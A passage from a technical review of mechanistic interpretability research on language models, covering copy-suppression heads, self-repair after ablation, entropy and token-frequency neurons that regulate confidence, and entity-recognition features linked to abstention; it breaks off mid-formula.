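One head's mature weights were enough to reverse the average preference at all three sizes and raise accuracy to between 69% and 89%, but not to reproduce the finished models' full performance. The finished models also depend only partly on the head. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced its output at the end of training, the gap shrank by 1.59 to 2.66 logits, but the models still chose the right name at least 78% of the time.

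These heads lower the wrong name, "John", whereas GPT-2's negative name movers lower the right one, "Mary". The search procedures partly explain the difference. Dahiya and Blondin selected the head whose removal hurt the right answer most, so they would have passed over any head that lowered it. But both results could also come from a single rule, which is to lower whichever name earlier heads have copied. In GPT-2, the S-Inhibition Heads direct the name movers' attention to "Mary", so the name movers copy "Mary" and head 10.7 lowers it. In a model whose earlier heads copy "John", a head following the same rule would lower "John" and improve the answer.

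Whether the Pythia heads follow that rule is less certain. They attend to an earlier word and lower it, which are the second and third steps of copy suppression. The first step would also require their attention to depend on earlier layers predicting the word. They might instead respond to the repetition itself, as the S-Inhibition Heads do. Those heads attend from the same final position to the same second mention, and they work by redirecting later heads. Replacing or transplanting a whole head changes both its direct effect on the logits and its effect on later heads, so the figures in the table may also include some attention inhibition.

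Copying develops before suppression, which favours the idea that suppression corrects crude copying. The evidence fits less well with the idea that suppression curbs extreme confidence, at least in these prompts. At the low point, the 160M model gave the repeated name an average probability of only 2.4%, far below the range where raising the logit further stops helping. But the prompts are a narrow sample of the text that shaped these heads. Dahiya and Blondin don't claim to know why copying develops first. There may be nothing to suppress until copying exists, or the order may come from the training data. Testing these explanations against each other would require interfering with copying during training.

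### Larger and newer models

Related reversals occur outside the three Pythia models. Dahiya and Blondin studied two GPT-2 models trained separately at Stanford. In both, the head that later supported the right name contributed almost nothing at step 1,500, but replacing it at the end of training caused a loss of 1.93 logits in one model and 1.51 in the other. In Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, and in OLMo-1B, they replaced the model's internal state at the second mention of the name. This helped early in training and did great harm at the end. The result shows that the role of the information at that position reversed, but it doesn't identify a suppressing head, and they don't claim that these models share a circuit.

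Evidence for copy suppression gets weaker as models get larger. McDougall and colleagues ran their attention test on every head in GPT-2 Medium, which has about three times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small. The two heads that stood out were among the three that worked most strongly against the right answer in the name task. In Llama models, they repeatedly found heads whose OV matrices mostly reverse what the heads read, as suppression requires. But when they compared the heads' outputs with the unembedding vectors, they found no other example of copy suppression as clear as L10H7. Suppressors in larger models may act on something more abstract than the next-token prediction, or suppression may be spread across several heads.

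Campregher's *Tracing Facts or Just Copies* (2025) provides some evidence that copy suppression matters for facts as well as names. The study uses texts that contradict what a model has learned. For example, if a question about where the Eiffel Tower is follows a false statement that it is in Rome, a head that lowers "Rome" will help the model answer "Paris". A general copy suppressor would also lower "Paris" if the text had correctly placed the tower there. Campregher found signs that the heads promoting factual answers work this way, rather than by detecting false statements, because strengthening them could also inhibit correct facts. The heads' behaviour varied with the subject matter and was more specialised in larger models, so a rule that describes L10H7 across all kinds of text may not carry over unchanged.

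Avoiding repetition doesn't prove that a suppressing head is active, either. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (Boguraev, Yao and Mahowald, 2026) tested twelve models, the largest of them Llama2-7B, on sentences where repeating a country is sometimes redundant and sometimes sensible. Listing France twice makes sense if Mary will study philosophy in France or Spain, or mathematics in Germany or France, because the two mentions belong to different plans, but it doesn't make sense after a plain list of countries. Most of the models with more than 400 million parameters repeated the country when the context justified it and avoided repeating it otherwise. The smallest model, Pythia 70M, tended to repeat whichever country came last.

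Boguraev and colleagues explain this through induction heads, which attend to the earlier mention much more when the context supports a repeat. They also patched the internal states of the two mentions of "France" and showed that each carries information about its own plan, which the heads can use to select what to attend to. On this account, the redundant word stays out of the answer because no head copies it strongly. A head like L10H7 might still reduce any remaining copying, but the models' answers would be much the same without one.

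## How removing one component changes what others do

When researchers ablate the name movers in GPT-2 Small, head 10.7 suppresses "Mary" less, because it responds to words that earlier heads predict. The ablation removes both the main contribution to predicting "Mary" and much of the suppression, so the output changes less than the name movers' own contribution would suggest. This is an example of self-repair, in which changes in later components offset the ablation of an earlier one.

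### Measuring the repair

Suppose a promoter adds 3 to the logit of "Mary" and a suppressor subtracts 1.5. After an experimenter ablates the promoter, the suppressor subtracts only 0.3. (These numbers are invented, as are the others in the table below.) The two components together contributed 1.5 before the ablation and −0.3 after it, so the logit falls by 1.8 instead of 3. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define

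self-repair = change in the logit − change in the ablated component's direct effect.

Here that is −1.8 − (−3) = 1.2. The suppressor still lowers "Mary" after the ablation, but by 1.2 less than before.

A backup head compensates differently, by replacing part of the removed component's contribution. Suppose the model also has a head that normally adds 0.2 to "Mary" but adds 1.0 once the promoter is removed.

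| Component | Before | After | Change | Share of self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promoter (ablated) | +3.0 | 0 | −3.0 | – |
| Suppressor | −1.5 | −0.3 | +1.2 | 60% |
| Backup head | +0.2 | +1.0 | +0.8 | 40% |
| Total | +1.7 | +0.7 | −1.0 | |

The last column uses a formula from McDougall and colleagues. If component c contributes x(c) before the ablation and y(c) after it, its share is

(y(c) − x(c)) / Σ (y(i) − x(i)),

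where the sum runs over all the components after the ablated ones. McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers and applied the formula to each later head's contribution to the gap between the two names. The two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, accounted for 39% of the repair. The denominator is a net total, so any head that did worse after the ablation makes it smaller and every other head's share larger.

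### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident. They ablated all three name movers at once to check that they hadn't missed any, and the logit gap between the two names shrank by only 5%. They then repeated their search on the ablated model and picked out the eight heads that now contributed most. Four of these had already behaved much like name movers before the ablation. The other four varied more, and two of them attended equally to both names and copied both.

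McDougall and colleagues used the weights to show that backup heads react to the name movers in the opposite way to negative heads. When the name movers copy a name, backup heads attend to it less. Ablating the name movers removes this inhibition, so the backup heads attend to "Mary" more and copy it. Much of the repair in this task therefore comes from less suppression by negative heads or less inhibition of backup heads. It isn't clear what the backup heads respond to, because removing the direction for "Mary" from the signal they receive made little difference to most of them.

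The name "backup" may also be misleading, because Rushing and Nanda report that these heads sometimes copy names in ordinary text with nothing ablated. The heads also start copying names when they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. This suggests that both groups respond to the same cue, and that the name movers usually act on it first.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that ablating the three name movers reduced the gap from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they held the backup heads at their original outputs, the gap shrank by roughly another 0.6 logits, so the rise helps preserve the behaviour. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) tested heads one at a time and found less uniform results. Three of the four backup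 heads that resemble name movers had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present. Another, head 11.2, worked against the right answer in the intact model but supported it once the name movers were removed.

Suppressors can also compensate for each other. Head 10.7 normally weakens the prediction of a word before head 11.10 responds to it. Ablating 10.7 leaves the prediction strong, so 11.10 suppresses it more.

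### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Hydra Effect* that self-repair isn't limited to GPT-2 or to names. They studied a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport a player is known for. They replaced a whole layer's output with its output on other prompts from the same dataset, and measured the effect on the logit of the model's top answer. For most layers and most prompts, this effect was smaller than the layer's direct contribution to the logit. They had expected it to be at least as large, because removing a layer should also damage whatever depends on it.

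Often one later attention layer made up part of the difference by contributing more. This is the Hydra effect in the strict sense, named after the monster that grew new heads. The late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. At middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The MLP layers' share of the repair grew with depth, and by layer 23 they accounted for nearly all of it. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network, but this model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary.

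Rushing and Nanda moved from whole layers to single heads, and from factual prompts to ordinary text. They tested several models, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama, on up to a million tokens each. Many heads in the later layers showed incomplete self-repair on average, but the amount varied so much between tokens that the average is a poor guide to any one prediction. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing a head that had supported the correct token raised that token's logit.

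Researchers have traced part of the repair to individual neurons that lower a token's logit less once the head promoting that token is ablated. In one Llama model, a single neuron made up for at least a tenth of the ablated head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons involved differed from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia 160M, no neuron ranked among the ten largest contributors to repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

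### Repair without a repairing component

In Pythia models, nothing comes after the heads in the last layer except the normalisation step, LayerNorm, and the readout. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair there anyway. LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and every remaining contribution grows. For a head in the last layer,

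change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect,

where the logit is measured relative to the vocabulary average. Say the right token has a logit of 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02 (again, invented numbers). The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. A 2% change in scale has hidden more than half of the head's contribution.

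Rushing and Nanda put LayerNorm's contribution at around 30%, but they are inconsistent about what this is a percentage of. They measure it as a share of the head's direct effect, clipped to between 0 and 100% on each token, but elsewhere they call it a share of the self-repair. They advise treating the figure as a sign that the effect exists, not as a precise estimate.

Attention can compensate in a similar way. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen et al., 2025) gives the example of a head that divides its attention equally between two positions holding the same information. If an experimenter suppresses attention to one position, the softmax moves that weight to the other and the head's output stays the same. The experimenter has to suppress both to see that the information mattered. This could easily mislead a test for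 attention inhibition, because a signal that blocks attention to one mention of a name will seem to do nothing if the head can read the name from another mention.

### Whether the repair is a reaction

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that it does have one. On their account, later components respond to the earlier component all the time, and ablating it reveals this response rather than switching it on.

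They tested this on four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the preference for the right verdict. Ahmad and colleagues moved these neurons' activations in steps from their value on one statement to their value on a matched statement with the opposite verdict. They call the setting λ. It is 1 at the original value, 0 halfway and −1 at the opposite value. At each step they measured how much various later units contributed to the right verdict. A component that reacts to damage should stay level until the signal gets weak enough and then jump. Instead, 68 of the 81 units fitted a straight line,

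contribution = b + γ · λ,

and for 52 of them γ was negative, so they contributed more to the right verdict as the signal weakened. Lines fitted at three settings predicted two further settings between them to within about 9% of each unit's range. In GPT-2 Small's name task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed such a line, all with negative γ.

This is good evidence that the response is gradual and already present in the intact model, but weaker evidence for a single mechanism. If λ is 1 with the promoter intact and 0 without it, the suppressor in the table above has b = −0.3 and γ = −1.2, and the backup head has b = 1.0 and γ = −0.8. So γ is negative both for a component that opposes the answer less when the promoter is removed and for one that supports it more. Ahmad and colleagues also studied only one task in the chat models, and chose units whose output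 weights raise or lower words for truth and falsehood. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the repair they checked. This doesn't contradict the earlier 30%, because they swapped a neuron's value for another natural one, which doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream as removing a head does.

Whole layers also show a graded response. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that when a scaled copy of one layer's contribution is added to the next layer's input, the next layer's opposition grows roughly in proportion. *Closed Gates Leak* (2026) attributes much of this opposition to neurons that are supposed to be inactive. In many newer models a gate controls each neuron, and the gate's output is slightly negative when it is nearly closed, so a large number of these neurons together damp the residual stream. They damp the previous layer's output less than they damp that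 layer's output from a different token, so they aren't specifically targeting the output they receive. A later component's effect can therefore shrink when an earlier component is ablated, even if the later one wasn't specifically suppressing it.

### What a single ablation misses

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how far one ablation can understate a component's importance. They tested every head in GPT-2 Small in two ways, using sentences with a repeated name and altered versions with three unrelated names. Replacing the output of name mover 9.9 in the original run reduced the logit gap between the names by only 0.29, which ranked the head twelfth of 144. Putting its original output into the altered run raised the gap by 2.58, which ranked it first. The difference, −2.28, measures how much the head's effect depends on the rest of the model. The second test can also understate importance.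 The heads that detect the repeated name show almost no effect in it because they behave like parts of an AND gate.

Suppressors are especially sensitive to the removal of other components. Head 10.7 reduced the gap by 1.25 logits in the intact model but increased it by 0.27 when the name movers were ablated, so someone who tested it only in the ablated model would conclude that it helps.

Automated searches for circuits can miss suppressors. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, a program that removes connections one by one and keeps those that matter. When ACDC scored connections by whether they raised the right name above the wrong one, it didn't find the negative heads at any threshold, since removing them improves that score. Scoring by any change in the output distribution recovered the negative heads, but only at a low threshold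 that also included many heads absent from the known circuit.

An ablation that doesn't change a model's output is hard to interpret. McGrath and colleagues show this with two toy networks in which a component contributes x to the output. In one, a later component cancels whatever the first contributes, so the output is zero with or without the first component. In the other, a later component outputs nothing unless x is missing, in which case it supplies x. Ablating the first component has no effect on the output of either network, even though in the second it normally produces the entire output.

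### Better tests and their limits

The most direct remedy is to ablate several components together. Gong and colleagues found that ablating the name movers and the backup heads at once did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. But it is hard to know which components to combine, because 26 heads have about 67 million possible subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random sets, whole classes of heads and a step-by-step search for the worst case. The random sets and whole classes suggested that their circuit was complete. With the search, however, they found sets whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently, by up to 3.09 logits, or 87% of the original gap.

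Removing more components isn't always more informative. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the 26 heads in the circuit reduced the logit gap between the right and wrong names by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads reduced it by 3.68. The other heads push the output toward the right name when the circuit is intact, but toward the wrong name when it is removed.

Gong and colleagues narrow the search by ablating a known group of heads and then ranking every other head by how much its own ablation effect grows. A documented backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best of the standard scores computed on the intact model. On other mechanisms, the ranking agreed only weakly with measured repair, with an average rank correlation of 0.12. The method is also poorly suited to finding suppressors that become less active when their promoter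 is removed, because their ablation effect shrinks and they rank near the bottom.

Path patching avoids much of the problem. It measures the name movers' direct effect on the logits while later heads keep their original outputs, so those heads can't compensate. However, a component that works mainly through later heads will look unimportant. Rushing and Nanda also recommend either freezing LayerNorm's scale at its original value or avoiding zero ablation, which changes the residual stream's length most. When Gong and colleagues froze the scale, the backup heads kept about 80% of their growth, so rescaling wasn't the main cause in that case.

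As a check that requires no ablation, Ahmad and colleagues used the weights to compare the direction each main neuron writes with the directions that later units read. The closer the match, the stronger the measured response tended to be, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 across the four models. But the comparison ignores sign, so it can't distinguish units that oppose the neuron from units that pass its signal on. It also predicted a unit's ordinary effect in the intact model about as well as its response to the intervention. A close match can suggest which components to ablate together, but it doesn't show that one would compensate for the other.

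## Neurons that lower the model's confidence

Copy suppression can reduce a model's confidence by lowering the probability of one word that earlier layers predict. Some neurons in the last MLP layer reduce confidence without targeting any particular word. They work through LayerNorm, the rescaling step that can also hide a head's contribution when researchers ablate the head.

### Confidence, calibration and entropy

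A model's next-token probabilities are calibrated if a token to which it gives a probability of 0.7 really does come next 70% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model departs from this. Researchers sort predictions into bins by the probability of the top token, find the gap between average probability and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n(b) / N) · |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|,

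where n(b) is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions. In 60 of them its top token has a probability of 0.9, and 48 are right, so accuracy is 0.8 and the gap is 0.1. In the other 40 the probability is 0.5 and 22 are right, which gives a gap of 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 · 0.1 + 0.4 · 0.05 = 0.08. This model is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second, but the absolute values hide the difference.

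Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability, whether or not it is right:

H = −Σ p(w) · log₂ p(w).

Entropy is low when a few tokens have nearly all the probability and high when many share it. Raising entropy makes the model less confident, so it improves calibration only where the model was overconfident. Entropy at one position is also a poor measure of uncertainty about a whole answer. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) points out that a model can be confident about each token it produces and still be uncertain about the meaning of the answer.

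### How an entropy neuron works

Training usually includes a penalty on large weights, so a neuron that keeps large weights is probably doing something useful. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues noticed a neuron in the last layer of a GPT-2 Medium model that seemed to be an exception. Its weights were the fifteenth largest in the model, yet its direct effect on the logits varied less from token to token than any other neuron's. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities the softmax produces, so the neuron appeared to do almost nothing.

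When researchers forced one neuron's activation higher, the entropy of the output rose sharply, but the rank of the correct next token hardly changed. They named it an entropy neuron and compared its effect to raising the temperature, a setting that divides every logit by the same number before the softmax. Katz and Belinkov had described neurons of this type in 2023 but had not connected them with entropy.

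In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) showed that entropy neurons work by writing a large vector into a part of the residual stream that the unembedding matrix barely reads. They found this part using singular value decomposition, which splits the stream into perpendicular directions and ranks them by how strongly the matrix reads each one. In GPT-2 Small, the strength falls almost to zero at about the 755th of the 768 directions. The entropy neurons write almost entirely along the last dozen or so, where a vector changes the logits very little.

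The vector still makes the stream longer, so LayerNorm shrinks everything in it more, including the parts that the unembedding matrix does read. If x is the stream without the neuron's output, and the neuron adds a perpendicular vector n that the matrix can't read, then

new logit = old logit · |x| / √(|x|² + |n|²).

If n is 1.73 times as long as x, the square root is twice |x| and every logit halves. For three candidate tokens with logits of 4, 2 and 0, this lowers the top probability from about 0.87 to 0.67 without changing the ranking, though most real effects are much smaller.

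Gurnee and colleagues also found a neuron one layer earlier that writes in nearly the opposite direction, with a cosine similarity of −0.886. Forcing its activation higher lowered the entropy. Adding a vector to the residual stream can shorten it only by cancelling something already there, so the two neurons may adjust a shared quantity up and down. For the same reason, an entropy neuron needn't always raise entropy, and they saw cases where increasing its activation lowered entropy.

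### Holding LayerNorm fixed

To see what these neurons do on ordinary text, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the loss changed, in either direction. They then repeated the ablation with LayerNorm's divisor held at its original value. The share of the effect that passes through LayerNorm is

1 − (loss change with the divisor fixed / total loss change).

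If ablating a neuron changes the loss by 0.010 on average, but by only 0.002 when the divisor is held fixed (invented numbers), then 80% of the neuron's effect on the loss goes through the divisor.

Fixing the LayerNorm divisor in GPT-2 Small removed much of the effect of six entropy neurons but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in GPT-2 Medium, two Pythia models, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. LayerNorm accounted for about 80% of their effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma. In those two families, most of the neurons' effect comes from changing some logits more than others, so they don't act much like a change in temperature.

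Dropout may explain some of the variation. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in whether they were trained with dropout. In the version trained with it, the ten or so directions with the least effect on the unembedding matrix's output had even less effect, which would leave more room for entropy neurons to write.

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed LayerNorm from GPT-2 altogether. They replaced its divisor with a constant, one layer at a time, and kept training the model so that it could adjust. In the original GPT-2 Medium, ablating the three strongest entropy neurons lowered entropy by more than 3% while changing the loss by only about 0.1%. In the version without LayerNorm, the same ablation changed neither. A control model that had the same extra training but kept LayerNorm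 still showed the effect, though more weakly, so the extra training alone can't explain why the effect disappeared entirely.

Removing LayerNorm also made GPT-2 Medium more confident. Its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its ECE rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints 0.0019 for the first ECE figure, but gives its interval as 0.018 to 0.020.) A check on GPT-2 Small suggests that the disabled neurons were not the only cause. When Baroni and colleagues ablated the top three entropy neurons in the control model, its entropy matched that of the model without LayerNorm, but the two models' losses still differed by about 2%.

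The result is also weaker in the largest GPT-2. Without LayerNorm, GPT-2 XL had an ECE of 0.025, against 0.022 for the original, and its entropy was slightly higher than the control's. Baroni and colleagues report that ablating its top three entropy neurons raised confidence "rather than" lowering it, and present this as a difference from the smaller models. But lower entropy, as in GPT-2 Medium, also means higher confidence, so they must have misstated one of the directions.

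### Neurons that act on common words or sets of words

When the context doesn't help predict the next token, a model can do reasonably well by giving each token a probability proportional to its frequency. Stolfo and colleagues compared the output of Pythia 410M with the publicly available token frequencies of its training data, and found that the two were closer when the model's entropy was higher. They then looked for neurons, which they call token frequency neurons, that move the output toward or away from the token frequency distribution.

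Such a neuron changes each logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency f(w):

new logit = old logit + α · log f(w).

This multiplies the token's weight in the softmax by f(w) to the power α. A token 1,000 times as common as another gains a factor of about 2 over it if α is 0.1, and loses the same factor if α is −0.1.

To test for this, Stolfo and colleagues ablated a neuron and restored the part of the logits that varied with token frequency. In GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B, restoring that part removed about 60% of the effect of the strongest token frequency neurons. The GPT-2 result uses frequencies from a similar dataset because OpenAI didn't release the original training text.

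Neuron 417 in layer 23 of Pythia 410M suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. This brings the output closer to the token frequency distribution, because the model on average gives common tokens even more probability than their frequency justifies. Correcting this excess lowers the model's confidence. On repeated text, however, reducing the neuron's activity raised entropy, so there it had been making the model more confident. Stolfo and colleagues take this as a sign that different mechanisms balance each other, but that doesn't explain why the same neuron lowers confidence in one case and raises it in the other.

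Other late neurons suppress a narrow set of tokens, such as years or tokens with an opening parenthesis. These neurons suddenly become more common near the end of GPT-2 Medium. Gurnee and colleagues found the same increase in five Pythia models, from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, so GPT-2 Medium's shared embedding matrix isn't the only cause.

Several neurons often promote the same set of tokens that several others suppress. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that each neuron computes a partly independent estimate of whether, for example, a year comes next, and that their combined output is better calibrated than any single estimate. This fits the finding that the suppressing neurons are most active when such a token is plausible. But the evidence is limited to the neurons' weights and activity, and only ablating the neurons could show that calibration gets worse without them.

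### Holding back on repeated text

High confidence is justified on repeated text because induction heads can find the earlier copy and continue it. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small 100-token passages, each immediately repeated. On the second copy, the model's loss and entropy fell, and the activations of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially.

They then capped each neuron's activation during the second copy at its average during the first. Capping neuron 2378 in the last layer reduced entropy by up to 70%, so the neuron had been making the model much less certain. In natural text that repeated a six-token sequence, the reduction was at most 20%. Capping two of the other neurons slightly raised entropy, so not every entropy neuron lowers confidence in this setting.

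Neuron 2378 slightly increases the loss when the model is right and reduces it by more when the model is confidently wrong. In one passage of web text, GPT-2 Small confidently but wrongly predicted "otherapy" after the fragment "Mes". The neuron was active there and reduced the loss. Wang and colleagues had guessed that the heads that make "Mary" a less likely prediction hedge in this way. The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B shows the same trade-off.

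Another neuron, 2870, is most active at the start of a repetition. If a text mentions "Mr. Smith" and later another "Mr.", a different name could easily follow. After several more matching words, an exact copy is more likely.

To find out what activates neuron 2378, Stolfo and colleagues forced induction heads to attend only to the first token of the text. This nearly switches a head off, because heads typically write little from that token. In GPT-2 Medium, Gurnee and colleagues found that the vector a typical head writes from the first token is 19.4 times shorter than those it writes from other tokens. Disabling the strongest induction head in this way lowered the neuron's average activation from about 9 to about 4, and disabling two more brought it close to its level on the first copy.

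The neuron seems to respond to repetition in general, not to the particular word that should come next. L10H7, by contrast, has to match a predicted word with its earlier occurrence. When Stolfo and colleagues replaced the strongest head's output with its average over many repeated passages, most of the information about which word to copy was lost, but the neuron's activation stayed at about 8. Adding the average output to the first copy had little effect, however, so the signal from the induction heads can't be sufficient. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that the neuron also needs a signal from heads that detect repeated tokens.

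### Effects on what the model copies

If entropy neurons reduce a model's confidence in copying, removing them might make it copy more. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) tested this in five models with prompts that contradict what the model has learned, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". They recorded whether the model gave the answer in the prompt ("Italy"), the answer it had learned ("France") or neither, then replaced the entropy neurons' activations with their average values. As a control, they ablated 100 random sets of the same number of neurons.

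| Model | Prompts where the type of answer changed | From neither to the text's answer (random neurons) | From the learned answer to the text's (random neurons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.3% | 3.3% (0.4%) | 0.0% (1.2%) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.1% | 2.0% (0.7%) | 0.0% (0.3%) |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.0% | 2.5% (0.3%) | 0.4% (0.2%) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.5% | 0.0% (0.3%) | 2.2% (0.6%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.5% | 6.2% (0.2%) | 0.5% (0.9%) |

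Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying from the text. The third column supports this in every model except Mistral-7B. The last column gives much less support to their suggestion that the neurons also favour learned knowledge over the text. In three of the five models, ablating random neurons moved more answers from "France" to "Italy" than ablating entropy neurons did.

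Changed answers are rare, and rescaling can't cause them. Tighidet and colleagues always took the model's top token, and dividing all the logits by the same number never changes which is largest. These neurons are in the last layer, so they can affect a prediction only through the final LayerNorm and the readout. Every changed answer must therefore come from the smaller part of the neurons' output that affects some logits more than others.

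The results also depend heavily on the choice of ablation. Setting the neurons in Llama-3-8B to their average activations changed the type of answer on 0.5% of prompts, but setting them about three standard deviations above average changed it on 99.5%. The higher figure reflects the damage an extreme value can do, so it is no guide to the neurons' normal role.

### Whether flattening counts as suppression

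An entropy neuron doesn't target a particular token, so it doesn't fit the definition of output suppression. For example, subtracting the average from the logits 4, 2 and 0 gives differences of 2, 0 and −2. Halving these differences gives 1, 0 and −1, so the leading candidate falls relative to the average and the last one rises. The table compares halving with lowering only the leading candidate until it reaches the same probability.

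| Case | Logits | Probabilities | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4, 2, 0 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 0.64 bits |
| Halving every logit | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 1.20 bits |
| Lowering only the first by 1.18 | 2.82, 2, 0 | 0.67, 0.29, 0.04 | 1.09 bits |

Lowering one candidate's logit doesn't change the relative probabilities of the others, so the second is still about seven times as likely as the third. Halving every logit reduces that ratio to less than three. Targeted suppression can also change which candidate is most likely, as L10H7 does when it lowers "love". Pure flattening can't, so a model that always picks its most likely token would produce the same text with or without it. If the model samples from the probabilities, flattening makes unlikely tokens appear more often.

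Entropy neurons are therefore better described as suppressing confidence than as suppressing words. Token frequency neurons are an intermediate case, since the one in Pythia 410M lowers the logits of identifiable tokens, but of a very large number of them. The neurons that lower the logits of years or parentheses are ordinary output suppressors.

### From base models to chat models

Most of these experiments used base models, which have only learned to predict text. Developers turn a base model into a chat model by post-training it on instructions and on examples or ratings of good answers. Earlier research had found that post-training tends to make models overconfident. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) asked whether changes in entropy neurons could be the reason.

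To identify entropy neurons, Du and colleagues took the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest output weights and picked the ten whose direct effect on the logits varied least between tokens. In Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, eight to ten of the ten were the same before and after post-training. For the shared neurons, a score combining the size of the weights with this variation generally changed by less than 1% of its usual value. They concluded that entropy neurons can't explain the difference in confidence between the base and post-trained models.

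The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that post-training barely changes what these neurons write when they are active. Post-training could still change how active they are, and Du and colleagues didn't compare activations or ablate the neurons. Neurons can also keep their characteristic weights but lose their effect, as the entropy neurons did in Baroni and colleagues' models. After LayerNorm was removed, ablating them no longer did anything.

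The selection method may also have missed some relevant neurons. In Llama-3-8B, a close relative of one of the models Du and colleagues compared, Tighidet and colleagues found that the neurons whose outputs aligned most closely with the unread directions had smaller weights than most others. A search that starts with the largest weights would tend to miss them. A better test would select neurons by the directions they write to, then ablate them in the base and chat versions, both with LayerNorm free to adjust and with it held fixed.

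Even a clear result would apply only to next-token probabilities. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) notes that Stolfo and colleagues study the calibration of the output, not how a model forms a sense of confidence while it answers. When a chat model says it is 90% sure, that figure may come from something other than next-token probabilities.

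## Admitting ignorance and the features that prevent it

When a user asks a chat model about someone who doesn't appear in its training data, the model can make up an answer or say that it doesn't know. Saying that it doesn't know is called abstention, which is different from refusing a harmful request. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features that produce abstention seem to be active by default and inhibited when the model recognises a name. Other models seem to attempt an answer unless something in the question triggers abstention.

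### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, searched Google's Gemma 2 models for features that track whether a model can recall facts about a person or thing. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and asked the models for facts about each one. They labeled an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. These labels are rough, because a model can guess a fact about someone it has never read about.

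They then recorded which sparse autoencoder features were active at the last token of each name. For unknown entities, a feature's score is

s = f(unknown) − f(known),

where f is the fraction of names on which the feature is active. For known entities the two terms swap places. A feature active on 90% of unknown names and 5% of known ones (invented figures) would score 0.85. Some features might respond only to, say, unfamiliar players, so the researchers scored each feature separately on the four types of entity and ranked it by its lowest score. They also excluded features that were active on more than 2% of random tokens.

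The best features were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the top known-entity feature is active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine". The top unknown-entity feature is active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". Ferrando and colleagues also tested the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-entity features were active more often on these titles, and the known-entity features less often.

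Unfamiliar names may have little in common except that the model doesn't recognise them. An unknown-entity feature could therefore be active for any name until recognition inhibits it. Ferrando and colleagues didn't trace what activates the feature they found in Gemma, but similar features in Claude seem to work this way.

Researchers tested whether the features affect abstention by asking the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities. Without intervention, the model abstained on some questions about each type of entity. Adding the unknown-entity direction to the residual stream, at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's turn, raised abstention to nearly 100%. It also made the model abstain on a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-entity direction reduced abstention only slightly, though in one example it led the model to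 invent facts about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown.

The vectors they added were about twice as long as the residual stream itself, so these results show what a very strong push can do. A second experiment gives better evidence about normal operation. If d is the unknown-entity direction, scaled to length 1, and W is a matrix that writes to the residual stream, they replaced W with

W − W dᵀ d,

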